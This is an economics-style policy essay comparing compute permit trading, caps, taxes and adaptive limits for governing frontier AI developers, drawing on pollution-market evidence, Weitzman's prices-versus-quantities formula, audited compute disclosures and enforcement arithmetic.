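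In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting and policy group, considers rules that only delay training runs. If researchers keep finding better methods during the delay, the unused improvements pile up. Progress could come in a burst when the regulator approves a run, and the methods could leak to other companies or countries before then. Researchers need compute to find better methods, so a limit that also covered experiments would slow this build-up. A limit on final runs alone could make it worse, since developers would have spare chips to experiment with.

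Developers also do more of their computing after the initial training than they used to. Heim and Koessler's case for counting only pre-training has weakened because developers now rely on reinforcement learning, which can use a great deal of compute. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. Models also generate training data for their successors and write the code for experiments, and much of this looks like ordinary use of a finished model. A model can also perform better if it works on a problem for longer, and that computing happens long after the developer has surrendered any training permit.

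Finally, a developer can train on the answers of a competitor's model and get close to the same capability for much less, because the competitor has already paid for most of the computing. Under cap-and-trade, several companies could then end up with a capability that the leader's permits had covered. Lifland warns that auditors would need to check whether a company under a limit was using other companies' models for its own AI research, which its computing records would not make obvious.

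Compute is still a useful measure, because a developer with ten times the compute and similar methods will usually get a stronger model. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written for the state's governor, calls thresholds such as compute "often imperfect but necessary". It recommends that lawmakers provide for changing the threshold values and, if needed, replacing the measure.

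A standard is easier to revise often than a permit cap, because tightening a cap cancels permits that somebody may have paid for. Santiago cut the allocation per boiler in 2000 and again in 2005, cancelled the excess permits, and raised the number that newcomers had to buy from 1 to 1.5 for each unit of capacity. By 2007, 46 percent of the original permits were void. Coria and Sterner list these changes among the reasons trading never took off, since owners couldn't be sure how long a permit would last. Permits that expire every year would reduce this problem, but developers plan data centres several years ahead and would want to know roughly how many permits they could buy.

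### What each instrument has to measure

Permit trading needs an accurate count of every unit of computation, because every unit has a price. A standard may need only a rough count. Suppose the law limits a run to 10^27 operations and a developer's records show about 6 × 10^26. The developer has complied even if the true total is 50% higher. Under a permit scheme, the same error would let the developer perform 3 × 10^26 operations without paying for permits, or sell the permits it should have used for them to a rival.

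In a permit market, a small error in measuring a large company's compute could be worth a lot of money. OpenAI's 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 could run for about 15 billion chip-hours in a year. If permits cost $1 per chip-hour, a 6 percent error would be worth about $900 million a year to OpenAI, or to whoever bought the permits it no longer appeared to need. A regulator would also have to decide how many hours on one company's chips equal an hour on another's. Each conversion rate would shift money between competitors, and they would all lobby over it.

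A standard has less of this advantage when a developer is close to the threshold, and none when the rule is a limit that binds every day, such as a maximum share of compute for research. The regulator then needs the same count of compute as it would under a permit market.

Lifland argues that even rules about safeguards require regulators to keep track of compute. An inspector can check that a security team or a testing procedure exists, but a company could apply the required safeguards on the computers that inspectors know about and leave them off elsewhere. To rule that out, an inspector has to know where all the company's compute is and roughly what it is doing. Permit trading requires a more precise version of the same inventory.

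The other weakness of safeguards is that an inspector can more easily confirm that they exist than that they work. A developer could meet a testing requirement with a test that misses the dangerous capability. In that sense, safeguards are also a proxy, and developers under commercial pressure will tend to comply in the cheapest way.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four levels of assurance that outside auditors could provide. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. The second, recommended there as a near-term goal for the leading developers, gives auditors more access to confidential information and covers the company as a whole. The top two aren't feasible yet, and only the highest would let auditors rule out a serious deception by the company. According to the paper, an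 audit's conclusions can also become misleading within days or weeks, as models and the software around them change. A permit market would have to settle accounts using figures that auditors can't yet guarantee against deliberate fraud, while a standard with a wide margin could tolerate some of that uncertainty.

### The compute disclosures proposed in November 2026

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), by two more members of the AI Futures Project, contains the most detailed plan for producing such figures. Under the plan, each frontier developer would publish regular, audited accounts of how it uses its compute.

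The company would first log every job that runs on its chips. Each entry would record the chip-hours, the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. Entries for research jobs would also include the code and data, and entries for jobs that run a finished model would include the model. If an AI agent starts a job, the log would link the job to the agent, so an auditor could trace a chain of automated work back to its source.

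The company would then convert all chips to a common unit and use AI and human reviewers to classify the jobs. The main distinction is between work that makes models more capable and everything else. Research that improves both capability and safety counts as capability work. Dean and Larsen admit that a crisp definition is hard to find and that many cases are borderline. In their example, 66 percent of a company's compute goes to improving capabilities, including 2 percent spent on serving customers whose conversations the company later trains on. Another 19 percent serves customers whose conversations aren't used for training, and 7 percent sits idle. The rest goes to filters against misuse and to research that doesn't advance capabilities.

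The report would then come out, perhaps every two weeks. It would give the breakdown, the conversion rates, an estimate of the error and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe around 30 projects from outside the capability category, drawn at random, weighted by the compute they used.

If a company had put 5 percent of this compute in the wrong category, a random sample of 30 would include at least one mislabelled project about 79 percent of the time. If it had mislabelled 1 percent, the chance would be 26 percent in a single report but nearly 100 percent over a year of fortnightly reports. These figures are upper limits on the chance of detection, because someone still has to recognise from the description that the project is in the wrong category.

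An outside auditor would then verify the report. Lifland divides this work into checking that the compute the auditor can see is doing what the company says, and checking that the company has no other compute. The second check is harder, because the auditor can't tell from internal records alone whether they are complete. Outside records, such as cloud companies' bills and data centres' electricity use, would help.

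Dean and Larsen think the basic version of their scheme isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, since a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to get around it. They estimate that additional measures could keep the error within about 6 percent even during a slowdown. The figure comes from reasoning about a design, not from a trial at a working company. In the blog version, Larsen and Dean (2026) say they published quickly because of the urgency and aren't very confident in any one detail.

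How much a 6 percent error matters depends on the limit. If a company may spend 15 percent of its compute on capability research, an error equal to 6 percent of its total compute would let it spend 21 percent, or 40 percent more than the limit. That is still far below the 66 percent in the example, so a regulator could tell from the accounts that the company had slowed down a good deal. But the accounts would be a much less reliable basis for selling permits by the chip-hour.

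Dean and Larsen worry less about open lies than about gradual misclassification, in which staff put borderline work into whichever category is convenient without anyone deciding to deceive. Staff could also conspire without the knowledge of the company's leaders. Dean and Larsen recommend publishing the accounts where false statements are punishable, first in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires and later in financial reports or under dedicated regulation. They expect executives who are liable for false statements to make their staff check the numbers.

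### Can a fine deter a frontier developer?

As with pollution permits, a fine deters cheating only if the fine multiplied by the chance of detection exceeds the gain from cheating. Montero (2004), in *Markets for Environmental Protection*, shows that when inspections are random and the law caps the fine, every firm reports that it has complied, because admitting otherwise brings the same penalty. The reports are therefore no evidence of compliance. Firms with high compliance costs cheat until an inspector catches them, comply for one period while the regulator is watching, and then cheat again. If inspectors visit one firm in four each period, these firms comply only one period in five.

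Coria and Sterner found that almost 30 percent of large boilers in Santiago were out of compliance in an average year between 1997 and 2007. Officials set fines case by case, from $4.50 to $90,000. The American sulphur dioxide market, which had automatic fines and continuous monitors, apparently reached perfect compliance. In RECLAIM, where officials also decided case by case, compliance was between 85 and 95 percent. The comparison suggests that predictable fines improve compliance, though better monitoring could explain much of the difference.

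The sums are much larger for a frontier developer. Suppose breaking a compute limit is worth $5 billion to a company, roughly Anthropic's monthly revenue by the summer of 2026. The table shows the smallest fine that would make cheating unprofitable.

| Chance that the regulator catches it | Fine needed if the company keeps the model | Fine needed if it must also give up the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $50 billion | $45 billion |
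| 50% | $10 billion | $5 billion |
| 90% | $5.6 billion | $0.6 billion |

Many laws cap fines at a percentage of sales. At Anthropic's reported rate of $65 billion a year, a cap of 3 percent would allow a fine of just under $2 billion. If the chance of detection were even, that fine would deter only violations worth less than about $1 billion. A company with those sales could gain that much revenue by releasing a model one month early, if the model raised its sales by a fifth. If the company believed the training run would decide who leads the industry, the gain could be many times larger, and the fine would be too small to deter the violation.

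Raising fines is a limited remedy, because a company can't pay more than it has and courts are reluctant to bankrupt a large employer. Ordering the company to withdraw an illegally trained model may work better. In the right-hand column of the table, this power sharply reduces the fine needed when detection is likely, but hardly helps when the chance of detection is 10 percent. Withdrawal is also incomplete, because the company keeps what its researchers learned from the run, and the model may already have helped to build another. Much smaller penalties could be enough if they fell on the executives who sign false accounts, since an executive bears the whole punishment but receives only part of the company's gain.

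The small number of developers raises the chance of detecting violations. Santiago's officials had to inspect about 600 boilers once a year. A government could keep inspectors permanently at each of five companies for a tiny fraction of what those companies spend on chips. This concentration leaves a permit market vulnerable to manipulation, but it also makes both permits and standards easier to enforce, at least for the compute that inspectors know about.

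Trading still makes enforcement harder in one respect, because it gives every developer a reason to hide compute. Each hidden unit is worth the permit price, since the developer can either avoid buying a permit or sell one, whereas a company comfortably inside the limit of a direct standard gains nothing by hiding compute. Evidence from outside AI points the same way. In simulations of Santiago's market, Clerger (2016) found that permits met the pollution target at the lowest total compliance cost but not the lowest enforcement cost.

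Relying on deterrence also assumes that a fine after the violation is enough. A boiler owner who cheats for a year adds some soot to the air, and the regulator can tighten the limit the following winter. If the danger lies in a single model, a fine after the run comes too late, however large it is. The regulator would need to check a developer's compute and safeguards before training starts, and be able to stop the run partway through.

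## Should the limit fall on each training run, on total compute or on its price?

The law could set a maximum size for each training run, cap the industry's total compute and let developers trade permits, or charge a price per operation and let developers decide how much to use. The choice depends on how harm grows with compute and how badly the government might misjudge the cost of the limit.

### Total compute or the largest run

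Suppose a government caps training at 3 × 10^27 FLOP a year and gives each of three developers permits for 10^27, and that a run of 10^27 FLOP does one unit of harm. If harm is proportional to compute, trading doesn't affect total harm, which is 3 units whoever uses the permits. But if harm rises with the square of a run's size, three equal runs do 3 units of harm, while a single run that uses every permit does 9.

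| How the developers use the permits | Harm proportional to compute | Harm rises with the square of run size | Every model does the same harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three runs of 10^27 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| One of 2 × 10^27 and one of 10^27 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| One run of 3 × 10^27 | 3 | 9 | 1 |

Theft might fit the last column, since every company that holds a frontier model is another place to steal one from. Trading would then reduce the harm by leaving fewer companies with such a model.

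The square is only an illustration, because nobody has measured how harm grows with run size. But there is a reasonable argument that the worst harms grow faster than compute. Felipe Calero (2026) argues in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* that most of the harm from catastrophic misuse, or from AI that pursues goals its developers never intended, comes from how capable the strongest models are rather than how widely people use them. The largest run also affects what everyone else can build, because rivals can train on its model's answers. Job losses and the strain on local power grids probably depend more on total compute.

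If harm does rise with the square of a run's compute, adding a limit of 10^27 FLOP per run to the cap on total compute would keep total harm to at most 3 units. The per-run limit wouldn't be enough on its own, since ten runs of that size would do 10 units of harm.

### Hot spots and trading ratios

Pollution regulators face a similar problem, called a hot spot, when trading concentrates emissions where they do more damage, as it did with sulphur dioxide.

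One remedy is a trading ratio, which requires a buyer whose units do more harm to hold more permits for each unit. In the earlier example, firms A and B each started with six permits, and each of B's tonnes did twice as much damage as one of A's, so the total damage was 6 + 12 = 18. At a ratio of two to one, B must buy two of A's permits to emit one more tonne. If B does so, A emits 4 tonnes and B emits 7, and the total damage is still 4 + 14 = 18.

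For training runs, the ratio would have to depend on the size of the run as well as on who does it. If harm rises with the square of compute, a run of 2 × 10^27 FLOP should need four permits and a run of 3 × 10^27 should need nine. A developer that bought all three permits could then train with about 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP, and the harm would stay at 3 units. The trade would cut the industry's compute by over two fifths, so the buyer would have to value a single large run very highly.

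The ratio is only as accurate as the regulator's guess about harm. If harm rises with the cube of computing, that run of 1.7 × 10^27 does about 5.2 units of harm. A squared scale also rewards developers for dividing a run on paper, since two runs of half the size together need only half as many permits. A developer could train a model for six weeks, stop, and resume under a new name. To prevent this, the regulator would have to add up all the computing behind each finished model, including any model it was built on.

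Calero raises a broader objection to cap-and-trade for AI. A tonne of carbon does the same harm wherever a factory emits it, but a computing operation used for frontier research isn't interchangeable with one used by a start-up. A government could meet part of this objection by leaving start-ups out of the market. Differences among the frontier developers would be harder to correct for, because a regulator would need to know how much risk each creates per operation to set the ratios at which their permits trade, and nobody knows that.

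The objection also counts against a flat tax on compute, which charges every developer the same price for operations that may do very different amounts of harm. Calero likes taxes because they let the most valuable AI work continue, but he concedes that the companies willing to pay the most may also pose the most risk.

### What each limit leaves open

A limit on each training run caps the size of the largest run but not the number of runs. Nobody knows in advance what a permit will cost under a cap on total compute, or how much compute developers will buy under a tax.

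In the earlier example of firms A and B, a cap of 12 tonnes led to a permit price of $12. If cutting pollution turns out to cost both firms twice as much as the government expected, emissions under the cap stay at 12 tonnes and the price doubles to $24. Under a tax of $12 a tonne, the firms cut 4 tonnes instead of 8, so emissions rise to 16. A limit of 6 tonnes per firm also keeps emissions at 12, until a third firm opens and adds 6 more.

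For AI, the government's guess about costs could be wrong by much more than a factor of two. Calero gives the example of a government that wants no run above 10^27 FLOP. A tax set too low might deter nobody, and one set too high could stop far more work than the government intended.

### Weitzman's formula

In *Prices vs. Quantities*, Weitzman (1974) worked out whether setting the wrong price or the wrong quantity causes the larger loss. A regulator that knew every cost and benefit could reach the same result by setting either the right price or the right quantity. The choice matters only because the regulator has to commit before it knows what compliance will cost.

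Let *q* be the amount of restraint, such as tonnes of pollution cut or compute forgone. Let *B* be the benefit of that restraint, which is the harm it avoids, and *C* its cost to the firms. Weitzman found that the expected advantage of a price over a fixed quantity is approximately

σ²(*B*″ + *C*″) / (2*C*″²).

- *C*″ is the slope of the marginal cost curve. It is positive, because each further cut costs more than the last.
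- *B*″ is the slope of the marginal benefit curve. It is negative if each further cut avoids less harm than the last, and zero if every cut avoids the same amount.
- σ² is the variance of the regulator's error about marginal cost, meaning the average of the squared error.

A positive result favours a price, and a negative one favours fixing the quantity.

Suppose σ² = 4 and *C*″ = 1. For example, the marginal cost might turn out to be either $2 higher or $2 lower than the regulator expected, with equal chances. Under a tax, firms would then cut two units less or two units more than planned. This flexibility saves 2²/2 = $2 on average, because firms cut less when cutting is expensive and more when it's cheap. But varying the cuts also raises the average harm. If *B*″ = −3, the added harm is 3 × 2²/2 = $6, so the tax is $4 worse than a fixed quantity, and the formula gives −4. If *B*″ = −0.5,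 the added harm is only $1, so the tax is $1 better, and the formula gives +1.

The government should therefore fix the quantity where harm rises steeply around the target, and set a price where each extra unit does about the same harm. One of Weitzman's examples of a steep rise is the level of pollution that makes a river unfit for swimming. Another is a rescue that needs a certain number of aircraft. Offering a price per flight would attract the airlines with the lowest costs, but too few might come. Ordering each airline to supply planes would cost more but would be the better policy. Weitzman also notes that prices can go disastrously wrong more easily than quantities, because when marginal cost is nearly flat, a small error in the price leads to far too much or far too little of the activity.

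Uncertainty about the benefit of restraint doesn't appear in the formula, because on average it hurts both policies equally. This changes if the benefit tends to be high when the cost is high. Firms facing a tax then cut least when cutting would do the most good, and the tax's advantage falls by the covariance between the two errors divided by *C*″. In the second case above, any covariance greater than 1 turns the tax's $1 advantage into a loss.

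That correction probably matters for AI, because better methods make compute more valuable to developers and also make their models more dangerous. A tax would then restrain developers least when the danger is greatest.

Weitzman also extended the formula to several producers, comparing a tax with fixed quotas that firms can't trade. The tax compares better as the number of producers grows, as long as their costs don't all move together, because it lets the firms with low costs do more. Tradable permits also shift the cuts to the firms that can make them most cheaply, while keeping the total fixed. The table applies the same reasoning to five similar developers, with σ² = 4, *C*″ = 1 and *B*″ = −3. It assumes that permit trading works perfectly and that harm depends on total compute.

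| Correlation between the developers' costs | Tax against fixed quotas | Tax against tradable permits | Tradable permits against fixed quotas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.8 | −0.8 | +1.6 |
| 0.5 | −1.6 | −2.4 | +0.8 |
| 1 | −4.0 | −4.0 | 0 |

Frontier developers buy similar chips, hire from the same pool of researchers and sell to the same customers, so unexpected changes in their costs probably affect them all at once. If so, trading permits would add little flexibility compared with fixed quotas, and the main question would be whether to fix the quantity of compute or its price.

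### Permits with a price ceiling and a price floor

A government can combine a limit on total compute with a price on it. Roberts and Spence (1976) proposed such a combination for pollution in *Effluent charges and licenses under uncertainty*. The government issues permits, charges a fee for each unit a firm emits beyond its permits, and pays a smaller amount for each permit a firm leaves unused. The permit price can't rise above the fee, because firms would pay the fee instead, and it can't fall below the payment for unused permits.

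Suppose A and B have 12 permits between them, the fee is $18 and the payment is $8. If costs are as expected, the price is $12 and emissions are 12 tonnes. If costs double, the firms cut emissions until cutting another tonne would cost $18 and pay the fee on the rest, so emissions rise to 14 tonnes. If costs halve, they cut until another tonne would cost $8, and emissions fall to about 9.3 tonnes. Total emissions still vary with costs, but less than under a tax. The scheme becomes ordinary cap-and-trade if the fee is prohibitive and there is no payment, and it becomes a tax if the fee equals the payment.

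In *Simple Pricing Schemes for Pollution Control with Asymmetric Information*, Kennedy, Laplante and Whittington (2010) compare this design with a later one by Weitzman, which combines a tax with a penalty for missing a target set for each firm. They also study a simpler alternative, a price per unit that rises as a firm pollutes more, and show that under certain conditions the best price of this kind rises in a straight line. Unlike a flat tax, a rising price charges heavy and light polluters different rates, so they cut at different marginal costs and the total cost is higher. In the two-firm example, a rising price that brought emissions down to 12 tonnes would make A cut 5.3 tonnes and B cut 2.7. The cuts would cost about $50, slightly more than the $48 under a flat tax and well below the $64 under equal limits.

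Charging a fee for exceeding the cap makes sense if each extra unit of compute does only a little more harm than the last, but not if the government chose the cap because it believes a larger run could cause a catastrophe. In that case, the government could still charge for compute below the cap, but it couldn't sell the right to exceed it.

### When the regulator knows only the average harm

Weitzman's regulator has a good idea of how steeply costs and harm rise. *Prices vs. Quantities: Robust Regulation* (Kang, 2026) assumes that the regulator knows much less but has more tools. The regulator knows how strongly people want a product and how much harm an average unit does, but not whose use does the most harm. It can charge any schedule of prices, and it wants the policy that does best in the worst case.

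If the regulator doesn't know who does the most harm, the best policy is a ceiling on each person's use, with no tax below it. In the worst case, all the harm comes from the heaviest users, so total harm depends only on how much they use. Taxing lighter users would burden them without reducing the worst-case harm. The ceiling is also best if the regulator knows that heavier users tend to do more harm per unit. If it knows they tend to do less, the best policy is a flat tax equal to the average harm.

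In an example of the trade-off, three developers would use 1, 2 and 3 units of compute without any rule. Each developer's marginal cost of cutting compute starts at zero and rises by $20 per unit cut. A unit does $10 of harm on average across the three developers, but the government doesn't know whose units are dangerous. If only the heaviest user's are, each of its units does $30 of harm.

| Policy | Cost to developers | Harm if all are equally dangerous | Harm if only the heaviest user is dangerous |
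|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | $0 | $60 | $90 |
| Tax of $10 a unit | $7.50 | $45 | $75 |
| Ceiling of 1.75 units each | $16.25 | $45 | $52.50 |

The tax and the ceiling both reduce total compute from 6 units to 4.5. If all developers are equally dangerous, the tax is better, and the ceiling is slightly worse than no rule once its cost is included. If only the heaviest user is dangerous, cost and harm together come to about $69 under the ceiling and about $83 under the tax.

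Tradable permits for 4.5 units would have the same outcome as the tax, because every developer would face the same price. Kang's result therefore counts against permits as well as taxes whenever the biggest buyers of compute might also be the most dangerous. However, his model describes many small consumers, not a few rivals who watch one another. He also chooses the policy that does best in the worst case, so a regulator that knew more about each developer could do better.

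### A quota with no tax below it

A developer learns about its technology while building it, usually before the regulator does. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, model a company that decides at each stage whether to develop a technology further. The technology is either beneficial or harmful, and the company learns about it in private. The company wants to go further than the regulator would because it gains more from success or suffers less from failure. The regulator doesn't know what the company might discover, how quickly, or whether it can learn anything useful.

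Under the policy with the best worst-case result, the company pays a fixed fee to take part, pays no further tax as it develops the technology, and must stop at a hard quota. Below the quota, no tax distorts the company's decision as it weighs new evidence. If it becomes pessimistic enough to stop, the regulator, which is more cautious, would also want it to stop.

The quota guards against a company that is slightly too optimistic at every stage. Suppose a dangerous technology would eventually cause an accident, but none has happened yet. The company becomes a little more confident after each quiet stage and carries on, although a regulator with the same evidence would stop. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that a constant tax rate can leave society with arbitrarily large losses in such cases. If the regulator also learns, the quota should change with the regulator's beliefs.

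Their result depends on judging each policy by its worst case. A regulator with a reasonable idea of the harm each unit does might still gain from taxing those units. The model also has only one company, and a fee large enough to matter to OpenAI could keep a newcomer out.

### Limits on the rate of growth

In *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026), the company and the regulator can learn about a technology's effects from its use on a larger scale or by waiting. The company can't undo the larger scale afterwards, so waiting is safer, but it delays the gains. The regulator sets a cap for each period, which can rise over time and depends on new evidence. For AI, the cap on the size of a training run might double each year and stop rising if tests reveal a danger. The largest runs have recently grown fivefold a year.

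This adaptive speed limit gives the best worst-case result, whatever the company learns and however much it favours its own gains. The regulator never has to penalise a company for going slower than the limit, because the company slows down only when it expects to gain from waiting for more evidence, and society, which cares more about the harm, gains at least as much. If the technology can take only a finite number of levels, the speed limit is also the only policy with this worst-case guarantee that a later government would have no reason to replace.

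That last result matters because governments change, and a developer that expects a rule to be repealed may wait for the repeal. But the model has only one company and no foreign rival. It also assumes that the regulator can observe the level of the technology and enforce the cap perfectly. A limit on compute growth would not cap that level directly, so the level would rise faster whenever methods improved.

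Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, includes the rival country that Koh and Sanguanmoo leave out, but only through a deadline. The government promises that the chance of catastrophe will not exceed a set level in any month. It also promises that no stage of development will come more than 12 months late, so that the rival can't overtake. Whether it can keep both promises depends on how much protection a month of safety research provides, which nobody knows.

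As in the earlier model of racing companies, Gan assumes that development at full speed takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Both figures come from the AI Futures Project. Without safety research, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling permits, so safety research must halve the danger nearly six times. If a company puts all its compute into this research, each halving takes about 2.9 months at the productivity Gan assumes, and the work takes a little over 17 of the 30 months available. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can bring the danger under the ceiling within 30 months.

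One policy can keep them if productivity is at least 69 percent of the assumed level. The company spends the first year entirely on safety research and then develops its models at the original pace. Its total compute has quadrupled by then, so that pace uses only an eighth of it instead of half. At the 69 percent level, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 8 percent. But customers get no service for two and a half years and lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years.

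Gan compares the ceiling with rules that fix how a company divides its compute, and the comparison resembles Weitzman's. The ceiling limits the danger but not the delay. If safety research is half as productive as assumed, keeping to the ceiling requires a delay of 25 months, and if it is a quarter as productive, 52 months. Under a rule that reserves 25 percent of compute for safety and allows 7.7 percent for capability research, the company always finishes at month 30, but the danger varies. If safety research turns out to be useless, this rule raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the company spends longer operating dangerous models.

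All of these numbers follow from the AI Futures Project's judgements and Gan's assumptions, so they are not forecasts. A regulator would also have to measure the monthly danger, which no one can do. Even if everyone obeyed it, the scenario's ceiling of about 4.9 percent a month for three companies together could in principle allow a 77 percent chance of catastrophe over 30 months.

### Calero's three layers

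Calero wants governments to have a system ready for slowing AI development, although he is unsure whether they should ever use it. The first of its three layers is a hard cap on the compute each company may use for R&D in a year. The second is a tax on R&D compute below the cap, with a threshold high enough to spare small firms and a rate that rises as a company uses more. The third is a limit on the compute used in each training run. A company could get a higher R&D cap if the regulator approved its safety case, a structured argument that its work is safe enough. Calero would deal with mass unemployment separately, through a tax on the use of the most capable models.

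He wants to limit R&D compute mainly because it drives the discovery of better methods, which a limit on final runs would not affect. He estimates that R&D uses about ten times as much compute as final runs. The ratio was lower at Z.ai and MiniMax, but his argument holds as long as final runs use less compute than R&D.

The ceiling on each run matters more than Calero's term "backstop" suggests. Take a company that uses 10 units of compute a year for R&D, including 1 for its largest final run. If a cap cuts its R&D to 5 units, the company could still put all 5 into one run, five times as large as before. Its research would suffer, but it would have a much bigger model in the short term. If harm rises with the square of run size, that run would do 25 times as much harm as the old one. Calero also expects a huge run to be harder to pass off as customer service than many small experiments, so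 the ceiling helps to catch a company that misreports its R&D.

He chooses a cap for catastrophic risk because he expects the harm to jump at some level of capability, and a tax for wider social harms because he expects those to grow smoothly. Weitzman's formula supports the cap only if the government knows fairly well where the jump is. Suppose any run above a certain size would cause a catastrophe, and the government thinks that size is equally likely to be anywhere from 10^27 to 10^28 FLOP. Within that range, each additional 10^27 FLOP adds about 11 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe. Expected harm rises in a straight line, so *B*″ is zero and the formula favours a price.

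The case for a hard cap is stronger if it rests on the premise that the companies that most want compute are also the most dangerous, as in Kang's model and Weitzman's correction for covariance. A tax might also fail to deter the one run that mattered, and the government would find out only afterwards.

The worst-case models don't support the tax below the cap. Kang's best policy leaves everyone below the ceiling alone, and Koh and Sanguanmoo's charges a fixed fee and then nothing more until the quota. A government could still want the tax for reasons those models leave out, such as slowing the disruption to jobs or paying for inspectors. Faivre and Cen add that Congress can pass a tax with a simple majority, while most other federal rules on AI would need enough votes to overcome a filibuster. But they warn that companies might move their computing to places with lower taxes or pass the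 cost of the tax on to others.

Calero also argues that the tax would soften the sudden leap that could follow the end of a limit. As AI becomes more valuable, companies will pay the tax and expand, so fewer improvements go unused in the meantime. He admits that this makes the tax a weaker brake. To keep it effective, a government would have to keep raising the rate, with the same uncertainty each time about how companies would respond.

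He also opposes short, early pauses because the leap afterwards could leave less time to prepare when models are close to being dangerous, which is when he thinks safety research works best. The results of Gan's scenario only partly support this view. If a month of safety research is equally useful at any stage, an immediate 12-month pause devoted to it works best and reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent. If the productivity of safety research triples as models improve, and half of what researchers learned early on stops being useful, the best time to pause is month 9. But waiting until then lowers the chance of catastrophe only to 27 percent, compared with 30 percent for pausing at once.

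In Gan's model, an early pause lowers the chance of catastrophe by almost 5 percentage points even if researchers learn nothing from it, because the company has more compute afterwards and the resulting leap takes it through the dangerous stages faster. Calero considers the shorter time in those stages a drawback, because he expects people to use that time to prepare. Gan's result would weaken or reverse if danger rose more than proportionally with the speed of advances.

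Calero's safety cases are hard to reconcile with the models of learning. Koh and Sanguanmoo's quota changes only when the regulator's own beliefs change, because a company that wants more compute has an incentive to present its evidence favourably. A safety case would therefore need evidence that the regulator could check for itself.

Calero acknowledges that companies could get around the cap, for example by recording research as customer service or by splitting into several legal entities. He would check a company's figures by subtracting the computing it uses to serve customers from all the computing it owns, and would count related companies as one. For companies that rent their chips, the check would have to start from cloud companies' records or from audited disclosures like those Dean and Larsen proposed.

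The same cap for every company would also affect only the leaders. If OpenAI divided its computing evenly between research and customers, it was using around 870,000 H100-equivalents for R&D at the end of 2025. A cap of 600,000 would have cut that by almost a third, but would have barely affected SpaceXAI, which had about 615,000 for all purposes. Calero notes that followers would then catch up, which makes some risks worse. He adds that companies learn from one another's published research, so capping each one may slow the field less than it slows the leader. He suggests that a cap on the whole field might be needed as well. If five developers shared such a cap, the government would again have to decide how to divide it and whether to let them trade their shares.

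## How well would the proposed permit schemes for AI work?

Four published proposals would let companies buy, and in most cases trade, the right to use computing for AI. Two would apply to frontier training runs, one to the computing used to serve customers, and one to a country's entire output of chips and robots. Nobody appears to have estimated how much any of them would save compared with a direct standard, so the case for each depends on how sound its design is.

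### Risk-weighted permits

The proposal closest to cap-and-trade for frontier training is Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, published on the World Economic Forum's website in February 2026. A regulator would identify high-stakes runs by their compute and related signs of capability, then cap the total compute available for those runs in a given period. Developers would need tradable permits for the compute they used. Independent evaluators would assess each developer's safeguards and the risk of misuse, and their findings would set a multiplier that raised or lowered the number of permits the developer needed per unit of compute. The regulator would enforce the system with random audits and escalating penalties.

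Suppose a permit costs $1 per H100-hour. At 40 percent of the chip's top speed, a run of 10^27 FLOP takes about 340 million H100-hours, so the permits cost $340 million if the multiplier is 1. Safeguards that lower the multiplier to 0.5 save the developer $170 million, so it gains if they cost less than that. For a run a tenth of the size, the saving is only $17 million. The scheme therefore gives the strongest incentive to the developers with the largest runs. It also keeps rewarding improvement, whereas a fixed requirement gives developers no further incentive once they have met it.

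The multiplier also means that the government caps compute adjusted for safeguards, not total compute. Suppose it issues permits for 3 × 10^27 operations. The industry can use that much compute if every developer has a multiplier of 1, but 5 × 10^27 if they all have a multiplier of 0.6. This is the right result if the safeguards really have cut the danger of each operation by 40 percent. If they have made no difference, total risk has risen by two thirds, and the regulator still records every developer as within the cap. One developer could also buy most of the permits and concentrate the compute in a single model, unless the multiplier rises with the size of a run as well as depending on the developer's safeguards.

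Christoph compares his weights with the capital rules for banks, which he thinks involve the same trade-offs between measurability, gaming and enforcement. A bank has to fund part of its lending with its shareholders' money, called capital, to absorb losses. The international Basel accord of 1988 set the basic requirement at 8 percent of each loan multiplied by a risk weight. The weight was zero for loans to the governments of rich countries, 0.5 for mortgages and 1 for loans to ordinary companies. A $100 million company loan therefore needed $8 million of capital, whether the borrower was very safe or close to failing. Safe loans earned less interest for the same capital, so banks had a reason to package and sell them and keep the riskier ones. Many did, which raised their real risk without changing their measured risk.

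Regulators tried finer weights in 2004, when they let large banks use their own models to estimate how risky their loans were. A bank whose model estimated less risk needed less capital, and banks' estimates for similar loans varied widely. In 2017, regulators agreed that a bank's models may not reduce its risk-weighted assets below 72.5 percent of what the standard weights would give.

Developers could game a multiplier whether evaluators used a few broad categories or finer judgements. With broad categories, a developer would do the cheapest thing that put it in a better one, such as buying an undemanding security audit. With finer judgements, it would try to influence the evaluators, since every 0.1 off the multiplier is worth $34 million in the example. A floor like the one for banks would limit the gains. At 72.5 percent, permits for 3 × 10^27 operations could never cover more than about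 4.1 × 10^27.

Bank supervisors can compare a risk model's predictions with what happened, because thousands of borrowers default every year. AI evaluators have no such record for the catastrophes that a limit on frontier training is meant to prevent. They would also have to set the multiplier before the run, when the AI model doesn't exist yet, so the multiplier would mostly reflect the developer's earlier models, its security and its plans.

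The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026, considers outside risk assessments for a different purpose, to limit how much danger each company may create. The group expects companies to press assessors for low estimates, so it would average several assessors' estimates, giving each assessor the same weight for every company. It also warns that a malicious government could turn subjective assessments against a company it disliked, which is harder to do with a compute limit that applies to everyone equally. Both concerns apply to Christoph's multiplier. Averaging would help with the first, provided that the assessors didn't all depend on the same few developers for work.

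Random audits are less suited to AI training runs than to pollution. Christoph aims to make compliance cheaper than evasion without policing every run as it happens. But with only about five developers to inspect, random audits save a government very little. Another problem is that escalating penalties are lightest for a first violation, which may be the only one that matters.

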